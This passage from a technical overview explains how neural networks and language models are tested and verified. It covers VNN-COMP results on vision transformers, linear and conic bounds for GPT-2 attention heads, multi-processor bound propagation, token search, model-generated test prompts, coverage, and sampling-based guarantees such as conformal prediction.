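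A tester also needs a condition that identifies a bad reply. No formula defines whether a summary is accurate or medical advice is dangerous. A tester could train a second network to grade replies and encode both networks for the solver. The solver would then look for any reply with a bad grade, including good replies that the second network grades incorrectly.

### Vision transformers in VNN-COMP

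A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Pixel values are continuous, so testers can still use the L-infinity distance. The benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 has two such networks for CIFAR-10, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and three heads per layer. One has two layers and cuts each image into only 4 patches, while the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Their creators replaced the usual rescaling step with one that is linear once training ends. The networks label 60% and 62% of unaltered images correctly.

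Each of the 200 problems is to determine, within 100 seconds, whether changing pixels by at most one grey level each can alter the label.

| Tool | Problems reported as proved |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

ACT's perfect score may include false proofs. The benchmark excludes images for which a thorough gradient attack found an adversarial example, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, compared with one from α,β-CROWN. The 123 proofs are therefore a safer measure of what current tools can do. The benchmark also excludes images that simple bound propagation could settle, so the success rate on unfiltered images would be higher. No tool found a counterexample, so the benchmark produced no new test inputs.

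Some of the competition's image generators, on which α,β-CROWN left only one problem undecided, also contain vision transformers, but they have only five inputs.

### Linear programs for the heads of GPT-2

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes earlier verifiers, including DeepT for transformers, that enclose a language network's possible values in simpler shapes. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still calls transformer verification underexplored.

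Ataei applies an LP directly to attention. Its variables are the attention weights, which must add up to 1 and stay within limits computed from the scores. For example, if three tokens have values of 1, 0 and −1 and attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the head's output is 0.3. If each weight can change by up to 0.1, the LP moves 0.1 from the last token to the first and gives an upper limit of 0.5 on the output. A simple program can solve such an LP by repeatedly moving weight from tokens with low values to tokens with high ones, and it took 1.4 seconds for a million tokens.

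The limit can be too high because the LP treats weights and values as independent. A change that raises a token's weight may also lower its value, and then no input reaches the limit. Ataei's second method accounts for this dependence by using conic programming, a generalisation of linear programming that allows certain curved constraints. For small changes, halving the permitted change halves the LP's error but cuts the conic method's error to about a quarter.

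On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the conic method gave tighter limits than CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. These limits cover changes to a single head's numerical inputs, but not which texts could cause those changes or whether the model's reply would differ. The developers of NeuralSAT have also begun work on whole models. Their 2026 paper *ZonoGPT*, cited by Ladner and colleagues, is about verifying large GPT models.

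### Spreading the work over several processors

Bound propagation normally must fit a network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds in the memory of one graphics processor. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) split them across two processors with techniques that developers already use to train large models.

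Tensor parallelism divides the matrices between two processors, so each does half the arithmetic. The largest network in the experiments had 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 ReLUs, with about 1.07 billion weights. Peak memory use fell from 26.8 GB on one processor to 13.5 GB on each of two. The bounds are valid for every input in the set, but the method is incomplete.

The bounds are much less accurate for deeper networks, because the program uses interval arithmetic for some hidden neurons to avoid extra communication between processors. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested three digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer. The bounds for the shallowest were almost identical to those from a single processor, but the difference was up to about 6 for the middle one and 790 for the deepest. A bound that loose is still correct but unlikely to prove anything useful.

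The other technique, sharding, divides only the stored weights among processors. Each processor assembles a layer's full matrix just before using it and deletes it afterwards. Sharding gives the same bounds as a single processor, and it reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks. It also works with branch and bound, but reduced peak memory there by about 3% at most. One digit classifier has 1.5 MB of weights, while the adjustable slopes for its ReLUs took about 1.5 GB because each subproblem needs its own set.

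These experiments tested only one transformer, one of the two in the VNN-COMP benchmark. It has about 75,000 parameters, which occupy 0.3 MB, yet ten rounds of branch and bound used 1,020 MB on each processor. One layer of GPT-2 small has almost 100 times as many parameters. Adding processors also does not tighten the relaxations of products and softmax.

### Searching over token changes

Testers can replace, insert or delete tokens and run the model on each new text. Gradients help less than they do for images because a replacement token's embedding may be far from the original's. A search can use the gradient to shortlist replacements, but it still has to run the model to check the effect of each one.

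For a text of 100 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 5 million ways to replace one token and 12.5 trillion ways to replace two. With a short list of synonyms, a tester can try every one-token replacement and prove whether any of them changes the result. A search over larger changes covers only a tiny share of the possibilities, so finding no failure proves little. Any failure it does find gives the tester a specific text to examine, though a person may still have to decide whether that text should have received the same answer.

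### Test prompts from another model

A second language model can write many test prompts from a tester's description of a situation or a kind of failure. A person or a third model then grades the replies. The prompts read like ordinary requests and can cover many topics, which random token changes rarely do. But the second model may keep producing variations on a few ideas and miss unexpected failures.

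Automatic grading introduces its own errors. Suppose 10 of 10,000 replies are bad, and the grader detects 90% of bad replies but also flags 1% of good ones. It will flag about 109 replies, of which only nine are bad. People then have to check about 109 replies instead of 10,000, but the grader misses one bad reply. The share of failures also depends on how the second model chose its prompts, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users would see a failure.

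### Coverage of language models

Coverage criteria can also guide the choice of prompts. A neuron in a language model has a value for each token, so a criterion must specify whether to use the highest value, the average or something else. In the experiments by Ren, Song and colleagues on five language models, coverage measured the variety of the inputs better than it identified errors. Coverage can help a tester notice that a set of prompts is repetitive, but high coverage doesn't show that the model's replies are correct. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* lists transferring coverage methods to other tasks and models as an open challenge.

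### Guarantees from random samples

Random sampling can put an upper bound on a model's failure rate without analysing its internal calculations. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 3,000 random prompts without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million prompts without a failure. The number of prompts needed doesn't depend on the size of the model.

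Conformal prediction uses samples to estimate a range for the outputs. In a common version, the tester works as follows:

1. Run the network on some random inputs and use the results to choose a preliminary range.
2. Draw m new inputs and measure how far each output lies outside that range.
3. Sort these distances and widen the range by the k-th smallest.

The next random input is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Its output therefore falls within the widened range with probability at least k/(m + 1), averaged over the possible samples. With m = 999 and k = 990, this is 99%. If every output in the range is acceptable, the next output is acceptable with at least that probability.

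The verification tool NNV includes a method based on conformal prediction. Kaulen and colleagues explain that this method can handle larger networks and inputs than NNV's other methods, but provides only probabilistic guarantees. n2v, NNV's successor in Python, has a similar option.

The toy network from the first section shows how much such a guarantee can miss. Its output y is at least 1.4 on only 1/300 of the unit square, so a tester who draws 99 random inputs has a 72% chance of missing that area. Conformal prediction can then use the highest output in the sample as an upper bound that holds for the next random input with 99% probability. This guarantee is correct, but a MILP would find the input (1, 1), where y is 1.5.

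Guarantees from sampling also apply only to inputs from the same source as the sample. If a language model's users start asking about new topics, or someone deliberately searches for prompts that cause failures, the calculated rate no longer applies. Tests from a guided search can't serve as the sample, because they were selected for their results. The tester also needs a reliable way to grade each reply, because an unnoticed failure counts as a success in the calculation.
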